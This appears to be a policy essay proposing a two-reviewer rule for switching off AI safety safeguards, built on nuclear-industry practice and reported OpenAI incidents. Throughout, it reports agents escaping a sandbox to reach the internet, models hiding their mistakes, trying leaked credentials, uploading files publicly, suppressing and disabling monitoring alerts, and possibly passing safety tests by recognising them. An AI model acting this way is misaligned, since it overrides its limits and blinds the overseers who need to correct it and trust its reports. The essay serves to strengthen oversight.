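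### The training run that did not stop

Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that around 20 September an agent found a gap in a training environment that OpenAI believed had no internet access. The agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

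This was a failure to stop work rather than a failure of approval. There is no sign that anyone had asked to train the model without isolation, so a second person had no exception to refuse. It is also unclear from Doan's account how long the gap had existed.

Acknowledging an alert shows that someone has seen it, but doesn't commit that person to doing anything. It may slow the response if colleagues think that person is handling the problem. Doan gives no reason for the delay. The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, much as a nurse in a primed check assumes that the first nurse read the prescription correctly.

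OpenAI had been slower on July 19, when its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert that led them to the problem. The September response still took at least four times as long as the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for the most severe alerts, though the September alert may not have counted as one.

A second approver would not have helped during those two hours. The run would probably have lasted longer if two people had needed to agree to stop it. One person should be able to stop work alone, for the same reason that one senior operator can depart from a reactor's licence in an emergency.

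Approval could have helped before the run, when a reviewer might have asked whether anyone had tested the automatic stop. It also matters before training restarts. OpenAI paused training with tool use on its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw, and said that it would not resume training the model involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, questioned whether the company would find the root cause or patch the flaw and restart as soon as possible. Whoever approves the restart has to answer that question, and after the events of 7 July there is a strong case for having two people approve it.

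### How often safeguards are missing

Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters on 29 September that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino reported on 2 October that Chan said running with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents. Chan did not point to a specific case, so his claim is an informed opinion.

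OpenAI's own account is good evidence for this. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" that it uses for external deployments. But it also said that before the July incident it was already monitoring many of its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Coverage was therefore uneven and did not include the ExploitGym runs.

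OpenAI had partly answered this sort of criticism before Chan made it. In mid-September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quoted Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, as saying that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but that the company could also change some things internally. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents.

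Staff need an exception to skip a safeguard only if a rule requires that safeguard. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, so repeating July's unmonitored tests would now break a written rule.

An approval rule governs what staff decide to allow, so it would not cover most of the six incidents that Fried and Sabin describe. In these, models did things nobody had asked for, such as hiding their mistakes, trying to use leaked credentials or uploading files to public websites. OpenAI announced at the same time that employees who are overruled when they want an incident disclosed can appeal to senior leadership. That would help someone in the position of the Watts Bar operators, although it applies to disclosing an incident and not to stopping a run.

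### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while experimenting with and training its models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and proceeded despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

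The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI has already acknowledged that it tested with safeguards off, so the state's allegation about internal policies matters more to the question of approvals. If a policy required monitoring or some other protection in July, someone should have had to approve going without it, and there should be a record. If no policy required it, OpenAI may have followed its rules, and the fault would be that the rules omitted the protection.

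California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the lawsuit goes ahead, it may reveal who approved the July tests.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Without details of each case, outsiders can't tell how many began with a decision to relax a safeguard, so they can't use the figure to estimate what an approval rule would prevent.

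In another of the state's claims, Bonta said that OpenAI itself had found in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an agent could remove a safeguard that people wanted to keep, without any human approval. A written policy requiring two reviewers would not prevent this, but software that requires two people's credentials to switch off monitoring might, provided that agents can't obtain those credentials.

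OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's disclosure supports his point about other developers, but his statement does not address whether OpenAI followed its own policies or who approved the tests.

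### Which cases a two-reviewer rule could have affected

The table separates the decisions from the faults because the Hugging Face incident involved several of each. The last column gives judgements made with hindsight.

| Case | Was the missing safeguard approved, and by how many? | For how long? | Could a two-reviewer rule have affected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym without classifiers | Deliberate; OpenAI's posts give no approver or number | While the evaluation ran, from 26 June or earlier to 19 July with a break | Yes, by adding conditions such as monitoring |
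| Restart of cyber evaluations at OpenAI | No approver given | 7 to 19 July | Yes, if one reviewer knew what had happened in May |
| Anthropic's tests without monitoring and classifiers | Not established | Not established | Possibly, if staff had to request it |
| Configuration errors in outside testing | An error has no approver | Not established | Only if the reviewers checked the actual settings |
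| OpenAI's September training run | No sign that anyone approved the gap | Gap unknown; more than two hours from alert to stop | Hardly; the main failure was in stopping |

A two-person rule that covered only requests to switch off safeguards could have affected one of the three main incidents, the evaluation that ended at Hugging Face. It might also have affected Anthropic's tests, depending on how their protections came to be missing. A rule that also covered settings would have been more likely to affect those tests. Neither version would have done much about the September run.

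Even in the Hugging Face case, where a two-person rule could have made a difference, it might not have prevented the incident. Two busy reviewers might have read that the test was routine, agreed that the classifiers had to be off, and signed without asking about monitoring. The rule would have worked only if at least one of them had treated a familiar test on a much more capable model as a new request.

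## A two-reviewer rule for exceptions at AI developers

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and argued in *The Atlantic* that companies building the most advanced AI should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express, he was criticising what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards.

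Robinson thought this had worked well for chatbots but was too risky for agents that can act in the outside world. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Fail-safes keep that mistake from becoming a disaster, and he said AI developers had nothing comparable yet.

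He also wanted developers to draw on people who already work this way. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. But he admitted that he was still working out what the change would mean in practice, according to iProfesional's *Otro especialista en seguridad deja OpenAI y critica su cultura de trabajo*. Temporary exceptions are a good place to start, because the nuclear industry has decades of written practice on them.

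OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). These measures are useful, but OpenAI didn't address who may switch a safeguard off. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, conceded more than the company did, calling the core of the criticism correct and agreeing that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI safety.

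Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quoted Achiam's reply and agreed with Robinson that developers need such practices, but argued that they would not be enough. He argued that people who don't share the spirit of a rule can get round it if they are determined to, and that ordinary careful engineering will not control a system far more capable than its makers. Robinson partly agrees, since he also called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

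A two-reviewer rule is ordinary safety engineering, so Mowshowitz's objection applies fully to it. The rule can stop a hurried manager from leaving a monitor off, but it can't help the reviewers determine whether a model passed its safety tests only because it recognised them as tests. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson raised this possibility in his essay.

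### What the nuclear rule depends on

Nuclear plants have detailed procedures, so an operator who wants to skip a step can see that the step exists and that skipping it needs permission. AI developers' policies seldom list safeguards in this way. To use the nuclear rule, a developer would first need a register of the safeguards that apply to each kind of work, with a sentence on the purpose of each.

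Approvers at a plant can also compare a change with the plant's safety report. Reviewers at an AI developer could use its safety cases the same way, but these are new, and nobody has decades of operating experience to check them against. Reviewers would therefore have to refuse exceptions more often because they know too little.

The regulator also tests and licenses one of the two people who approve a plant's temporary changes. Nobody licenses people to judge exceptions to AI safeguards, so each developer would have to set its own standard and could lower it when reviewers were scarce. Federal inspectors provide a further check beyond the plant's own reviews, and they found the unapproved change at Duane Arnold.

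An AI developer can usually stop a research run and lose only time and money. A reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down, because it keeps producing heat and needs cooling. Wrongly refusing an exception therefore usually does less harm at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, which is a reason to make the rule for developers stricter than the nuclear one. The difference is smaller for a model that customers already rely on.

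### The proposed rule

The rule in the table is a proposal. The last column shows which parts come from an existing practice and which are inferences that no developer is known to have tested.

| Part | What the rule requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Two approvals to switch off, weaken or leave out any safeguard on the register, or to restart work after a safety stop | Inference from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 |
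| Intent test | The remaining protections must still prevent the harm that the safeguard is there to prevent, or catch it in time; if not, the request goes to full review | Borrowed from the nuclear rule; the wording for safeguards is an inference |
| Reviewers | One who knows the current state of the systems and one from outside the team that benefits; neither may be the requester | Operating knowledge borrowed from the nuclear rule, independence from NASA; the bar on requesters is an inference from Watts Bar |
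| Separate judgements | Each reviewer records a decision and reasons before seeing the other's | Borrowed from the US energy department's guide and from hospitals; enforcement by software is an inference |
| Limits | A named model, place, purpose and group of staff; compensating measures; automatic expiry after 14 days at most | Compensating measures borrowed from the NRC, expiry from the 1982 form; the 14-day maximum is a judgement |
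| Follow-up review | The developer's wider safety group reviews the exception within 14 days of its start | Borrowed from the nuclear rule |
| Log | Every request, including refusals, in a log open to the board and outside evaluators | Inference, partly from the letters the NRC publishes |
| Emergency route | One person may stop work or add a safeguard, but may not relax one | Adapted from the nuclear emergency rule; the restriction is an inference |

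#### Coverage

The register has to cover training, testing and internal use as well as released products. It should list the safeguards required for each, including any that a team has never installed. Otherwise a team that leaves out a monitor has no exception to request, as may have happened at OpenAI in July.

The rule applies to a safeguard no matter where the requirement for it comes from. A developer may promise in its frontier safety policy only that risks will be low enough, then rely on a particular classifier in its safety case to keep that promise. Switching off that classifier should count as an exception even though the published policy doesn't mention the classifier.

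A developer could reasonably limit the register to safeguards it relies on in a safety case, a risk report or a decision to release a model. If engineers also needed two approvals for trivial changes, such as the colour of a monitoring dashboard, they would soon stop reading what they signed.

#### An intent test for safeguards

The nuclear intent test needs some adjustment for AI developers, because an exception to a safeguard nearly always removes some protection. A plant crew can use a different valve and still fill the tank, but a team that switches off a classifier loses the protection it provided. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the remaining safeguards, including any temporary measures, achieve the classifier's purpose.

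The register should already state that purpose, because approvers who write it when a request comes in could describe it in whatever way lets the request through. For the cyberattack classifier, the entry might give two purposes: to keep people outside the company from getting the model's help with attacks, and to keep the model from attacking real systems.

A short list of automatic referrals would also help, on the pattern of the federal test for changes to nuclear plants, where meeting any one criterion is enough. For AI safeguards, the full review could take any request in which:

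- someone outside the company could use the model without the safeguard;
- the exception would disable monitoring or the means of stopping the model;
- the model is substantially more capable than any that the full review has approved for the same kind of work.

The third criterion covers old test settings that staff carry over to a new model. It would have required a full review of the July tests if the research model was as large an advance as OpenAI's description suggests.

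Under the NRC guidance on that test, staff evaluating a proposed change treat any changes made since the plant last updated its safety report as part of that report. Reviewers of an AI exception should likewise see every other exception open at the time, because a request may rely on network isolation that another team has permission to relax. But if reviewers copied the NRC approach too closely and treated each exception as the baseline for the next, protection could shrink by small steps that all looked acceptable. They should instead compare the combined effect of all the open exceptions with the full set of safeguards.

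#### The two reviewers

Like the senior reactor operator on a nuclear shift, the operating reviewer knows what is running, what is broken and who is on duty. This person may work closely with the team. The outside reviewer must not need the results, share the team's deadline or report to the manager responsible for that deadline.

The software that handles the request should compare the names to stop one person from filling two roles, as happened at Watts Bar. It should also hide each reviewer's answer from the other until both have written one. Both reviewers say whether the exception should go ahead. The operating reviewer also writes what could go wrong in the current state of the systems, and the outside reviewer explains why the safeguard's purpose will still be met. They then compare answers and agree on conditions.

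Either reviewer can refuse a request, and being unsure is reason enough. The requester can't then look for a more agreeable third reviewer, but can take the request to the full review, which includes the refusal and the reasons for it. The NRC treats its own exceptions similarly, and its staff have no obligation to grant a notice of enforcement discretion just because a plant asks for one.

#### Limits and review

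Every request should use the same form, in part because a fixed form makes an empty field obvious. The NRC has a procedure for enforcement discretion partly to keep the format and content of requests consistent. The form for an exception to an AI safeguard should include the exact model version, the machines, the people with access, the reason, the compensating measures, and the start and end times.

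When an exception expires, software should restore the safeguard automatically, or stop the work if it can't. A team that needs longer files a new request, and after one renewal, any further request goes to full review. If a team keeps needing to remove a safeguard, it may be the wrong one for that work, in which case the developer should amend the rule openly.

The follow-up review is required even if the exception lasted only an afternoon. The safety group checks that the safeguard is back on, that the team stayed within the limits, and that the two reviewers applied the intent test correctly. It can cancel an exception that is still open. If it finds that someone used the short route wrongly, it also looks at that person's other recent approvals.

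Its findings go in the log next to the original request. The log should include refused and withdrawn requests, because a team that rewords a request five times until it is approved would otherwise appear to have asked once. The board's safety committee and outside evaluators should be able to read the log without asking the teams involved for copies. Some entries will describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so the public version may have to be a count of exceptions by type and duration.

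#### The emergency route

The emergency route for AI developers is narrower than the nuclear one. Anyone on duty may stop a run, cut a connection or switch on an extra safeguard without asking, but no one may remove a safeguard alone. A developer that is short of reviewers at night can normally stop the model and wait until morning, so it doesn't need that exception.

In September 2026, a stop failed at OpenAI, and a run went on for more than two hours after someone had seen the alert. Such a route should therefore give the person who reads the alert both the authority to stop the run and a working button to do it.

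Sometimes a change adds one protection and removes another. For example, moving a suspicious agent to a more isolated network might disconnect it from the monitor. One person can still stop the agent, but two reviewers must approve the move. They must also approve the restart, even if they need only five minutes to establish that the alert was false.

### A 72-hour evaluation, from request to closure

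In an invented example, a research team wants to find out how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. The model's misuse classifiers, which include the cyberattack classifier, would block many of its attempts, so the team asks to switch the classifiers off for 72 hours. The full safety review approved a similar test a month earlier, and this version of the model is only slightly more capable.

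The team leader files the request on Monday morning. It covers one version of the model, 300 tasks, 20 machines with no internet access and six named employees. The team proposes two compensating measures, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a time limit for each task. Both reviewers receive the request at ten o'clock.

The operating reviewer looks at the actual settings of the machines and finds that they can reach a software store shared with another project. Agents could use it to leave messages or perhaps to escape the test machines. The reviewer would approve the test only with a separate copy of the store and an automatic check that tries to reach the internet every ten minutes and stops the run if it succeeds.

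Separately, the outside reviewer, who works on account security and has no use for the results, notices that the form doesn't say who will answer alerts at night, and asks how the team knows that the stop button works. Raising these points doesn't require much knowledge of AI.

At two o'clock the software shows each reviewer the other's answers. Both think the test should go ahead, though they found different faults. They agree on four conditions: the separate store, the automatic connection check, a named person on duty at all hours, and a trial of the stop button before the model starts.

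The request passes the intent test. Only six employees can use the model, so outsiders can't get help with attacks from it. Isolation should keep the model away from real systems. If isolation fails, the connection check, the monitor and the person on duty give the company a good chance of catching the model. These protections could still fail together, so the follow-up review has to examine how they performed.

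The team makes the changes, and the trial on Tuesday morning shows that the stop button works. The exception starts at nine that morning and will end at nine on Friday. By Thursday night the model has finished 260 of the 300 tasks. The team leader wants one more day but has filed no new request, so at nine on Friday the software stops the run and switches the classifiers back on. Someone outside the team sends a prompt that the classifiers should block and confirms that they do.

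The safety group reviews the exception the following Wednesday. The monitor raised three alerts, all false, but the person on duty took 50 minutes to answer one at four in the morning. The group accepts the results, requires two people on the night rota for the remaining 40 tasks, and closes the record. The team can now ask for a short second exception with a better plan.

### A variant that fails

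Suppose the team can't get 20 isolated machines that week and proposes to use spare ones from the company's public service. The classifiers run separately on each machine, so the team can switch them off on only the machines it needs. The table compares the two requests.

| | Original request | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard switched off | Misuse classifiers | Misuse classifiers |
| Duration | 72 hours | 72 hours |
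| Machines | 20 isolated machines | 20 machines in the public service |
| Who can reach the unprotected model | Six employees | Six employees, and any customer whose request happens to go to those machines |
| Is the safeguard's purpose still met? | Yes, with the compensating measures | No |
| Route | Two reviewers | Full review |

The two forms differ in one field. For 72 hours, some outsiders could get help with attacks, which the classifiers exist partly to prevent. The team may expect only a few customer requests to reach those machines, and most of those would be harmless, but the two reviewers have no authority to approve this exception, however small they think the risk is.

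The full review might lead to a safe version of the variant, for instance one that first takes the 20 machines out of the public service. That version would be close to the original request. The failed test would have delayed the team by a day or two and led to a better plan.

A harder case would be a request to give ten vetted outside specialists access to the model. Because they are outsiders, the request goes to full review under the referral list, even though they may pose less risk than six careless employees. The list deliberately makes no exception for trustworthy outsiders, because reviewers would then have to judge who is trustworthy, often on the word of the team that invited them.

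### Why exceptions have to end

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of exceptions open at any moment:

open exceptions = new exceptions per week × average duration in weeks

If a developer grants ten exceptions a week and each lasts two weeks, an average of 10 × 2 = 20 are open at once. If each lasts 72 hours, or three-sevenths of a week, the average is about four. This calculation holds over the long run, even if requests arrive irregularly, as long as exceptions close about as fast as new ones open.

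A few forgotten exceptions can make up most of the exceptions open at any time. Suppose a developer grants ten exceptions a week. Nine end after two weeks, but staff forget the tenth until somebody notices it a year later. The average duration rises to seven weeks (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 52), and the developer has 70 exceptions open at once, 52 of them forgotten. If the forgotten ones never closed, the number open would grow by 52 every year.

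Open exceptions can also interact. For example, one team might relax network isolation while another turns off a classifier, each with a good reason when considered alone. Four open exceptions form six possible pairs, 20 form 190, and 70 form 2,415. Somebody has to know which pairs interact, even though most will not.

Short limits also give reviewers more to read. With a three-day limit, a project that needs two weeks has to file five requests instead of one. At ten projects a week, the reviewers would have 50 requests to read, and they would probably read them less carefully. The expiry date should therefore match the length of the work, up to a maximum of 14 days.

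### Objections to the rule

#### It slows urgent work

Delays matter most when the urgent work is meant to improve safety, as with tests run without classifiers, because they can leave developers guessing which safeguards to choose. Requiring a second reviewer also adds another person who can wrongly refuse an exception.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by keeping a rota of reviewers who aim to answer within half a working day, and by settling foreseeable cases in advance, as airlines do with their minimum equipment lists. For example, the full review might approve a standard arrangement for testing one model, so that the two reviewers only have to confirm that a particular test fits it. The rule doesn't delay stopping work or adding safeguards, since one person can do either.

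Some delay will remain. A team that discovers on Friday evening that it needs an exception may have to wait until Monday. That delay is better than having a tired engineer decide alone, but it hurts a company that competes on speed, and managers will be tempted to shorten the process whenever a rival releases something.

#### Signatures become routine

The Sydney hospital study supports this objection, so the rule has software hide each reviewer's answer from the other. Separate answers also let the developer see how often the two reviewers disagreed before they talked, which an audit of signatures can't show. The developer could also plant faulty requests and cancel them before they took effect. Suppose each reviewer misses 8 of 40 planted faults in a year. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same fault only once or twice. If they both miss five of the same faults, the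 second reviewer is adding much less than the developer thinks, and the developer should change the pairing.

Forty tests are too few for a precise figure. Reviewers may also become suspicious of requests that look planted, though a little suspicion would do no harm. The larger danger is giving reviewers too many requests, because they will then skim them no matter what the software does.

#### Both reviewers answer to the same executive

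In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both the research and safety teams would take over from OpenAI's departing head of safety. Under such an arrangement, a reviewer from the safety side and a manager from the research side have the same boss, and both know when that boss has promised a launch date.

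To reduce this pressure, the rule should bar the shared executive from overruling a refusal, choosing a replacement reviewer for the same request, or deciding the reviewers' pay and promotion alone. A team that disagrees with a refusal can go to the full review, and the board's safety committee can see the dispute in the log. NASA's separate chain of technical authority is a stronger version of the same idea.

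This reply is only partly satisfactory, because everyone in a company eventually answers to the chief executive, and reviewers can guess what is expected of them without being told. Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If a senior employee found it that hard, a reviewer on a weekly rota may not do much better. Reviewers who refuse an exception therefore need some protection from outside the company.

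#### Few people are competent to review

A small pool of reviewers can handle the work. If ten requests arrive each week and two people each spend an hour on every request, the reviews take 20 hours in total. Ten reviewers would each spend about two hours a week, plus time for follow-up reviews.

Finding a reviewer with the right knowledge is harder, because an operating reviewer needs to understand the developer's own systems. In July, even the leaders handling OpenAI's incident lacked knowledge that a colleague's team had. The log would help, since a reviewer could look up what happened the last time someone tried something similar.

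The outside reviewer can come from a wider pool of candidates. Robinson's complaint about hiring suggests recruiting people who have spent years approving changes at a reactor, because they know to ask who will answer the alarm at night and whether anyone has tested the stop. They would still need training in how AI agents behave, because they might assume that the equipment won't look for a way around the barrier, which is unsafe to assume of an AI agent.

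Some requests will raise questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a new model would hide its intentions from a monitor, and adding reviewers won't help. The reviewers should refuse the exception and send the question to the full review, which may also end in refusal. Mowshowitz's objection is right in these cases, because the rule can't fill the gaps in the science that it helps identify.

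#### Some safeguards should admit no exception

This is more a reason to limit the rule than an objection to it. The NRC does not use its notices to let a plant exceed a safety limit. Developers should likewise list safeguards that no pair of reviewers can switch off. Good candidates are the means of stopping a model and the monitoring of agents that could reach the internet.

An absolute ban may lead engineers to take a monitor down quietly when they have to repair it. The solution is usually to stop the agents until the monitor is working again. The engineers then need no exception, because the agents never run unmonitored.

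A company may also discover that a ban was a mistake, as happened with the licence at Three Mile Island. If the ban covers a safeguard on the list, the company should be able to change it only by amendment, which means going through the full review and the board and publishing a reason. That will be slow, but a developer can normally keep the model switched off in the meantime.

#### Outsiders should approve instead

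Robinson said in his WBOI interview that government could make redundancy like that in aviation and nuclear power an expectation. A stricter rule could require someone outside the company to approve every exception. An outsider has no launch date to meet, no shared boss and no promotion at stake, so outside approval would address the objection about the executive better than any internal arrangement.

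The nuclear industry doesn't go that far, and leaves temporary procedure changes to the plant's own staff. This is sensible because the NRC could not answer every question about a valve at any hour, and staff who needed permission for everything might stop thinking for themselves. The NRC can also require plants to keep records and send inspectors to read them.

AI developers have no outside body with comparable powers, and the voluntary arrangements are still limited. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to some internal resources, such as monitoring systems, source code and technical documentation. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects are also short. Apollo's team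 of six stays for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks.

The arrangement also limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Mint reported that they were dismissed for policy violations involving sensitive information, so they have their own dispute with OpenAI, but they had also been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

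An exception log would suit evaluators in this position because each entry would record who approved what, for how long and why, so they would not have to rely on conversations with employees. They could pick 20 entries at random, compare them with the machines' settings at the time, and report how many matched. They could also look for exceptions missing from the log, but that would require access to the systems themselves.

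Outsiders could then decide more requests as they gained staff and legal authority. It would make sense to start with requests that fail the intent test, because they are less frequent, carry more risk and can usually wait a few days. The two internal reviewers would still decide ordinary requests, and an inspector could read any of them.
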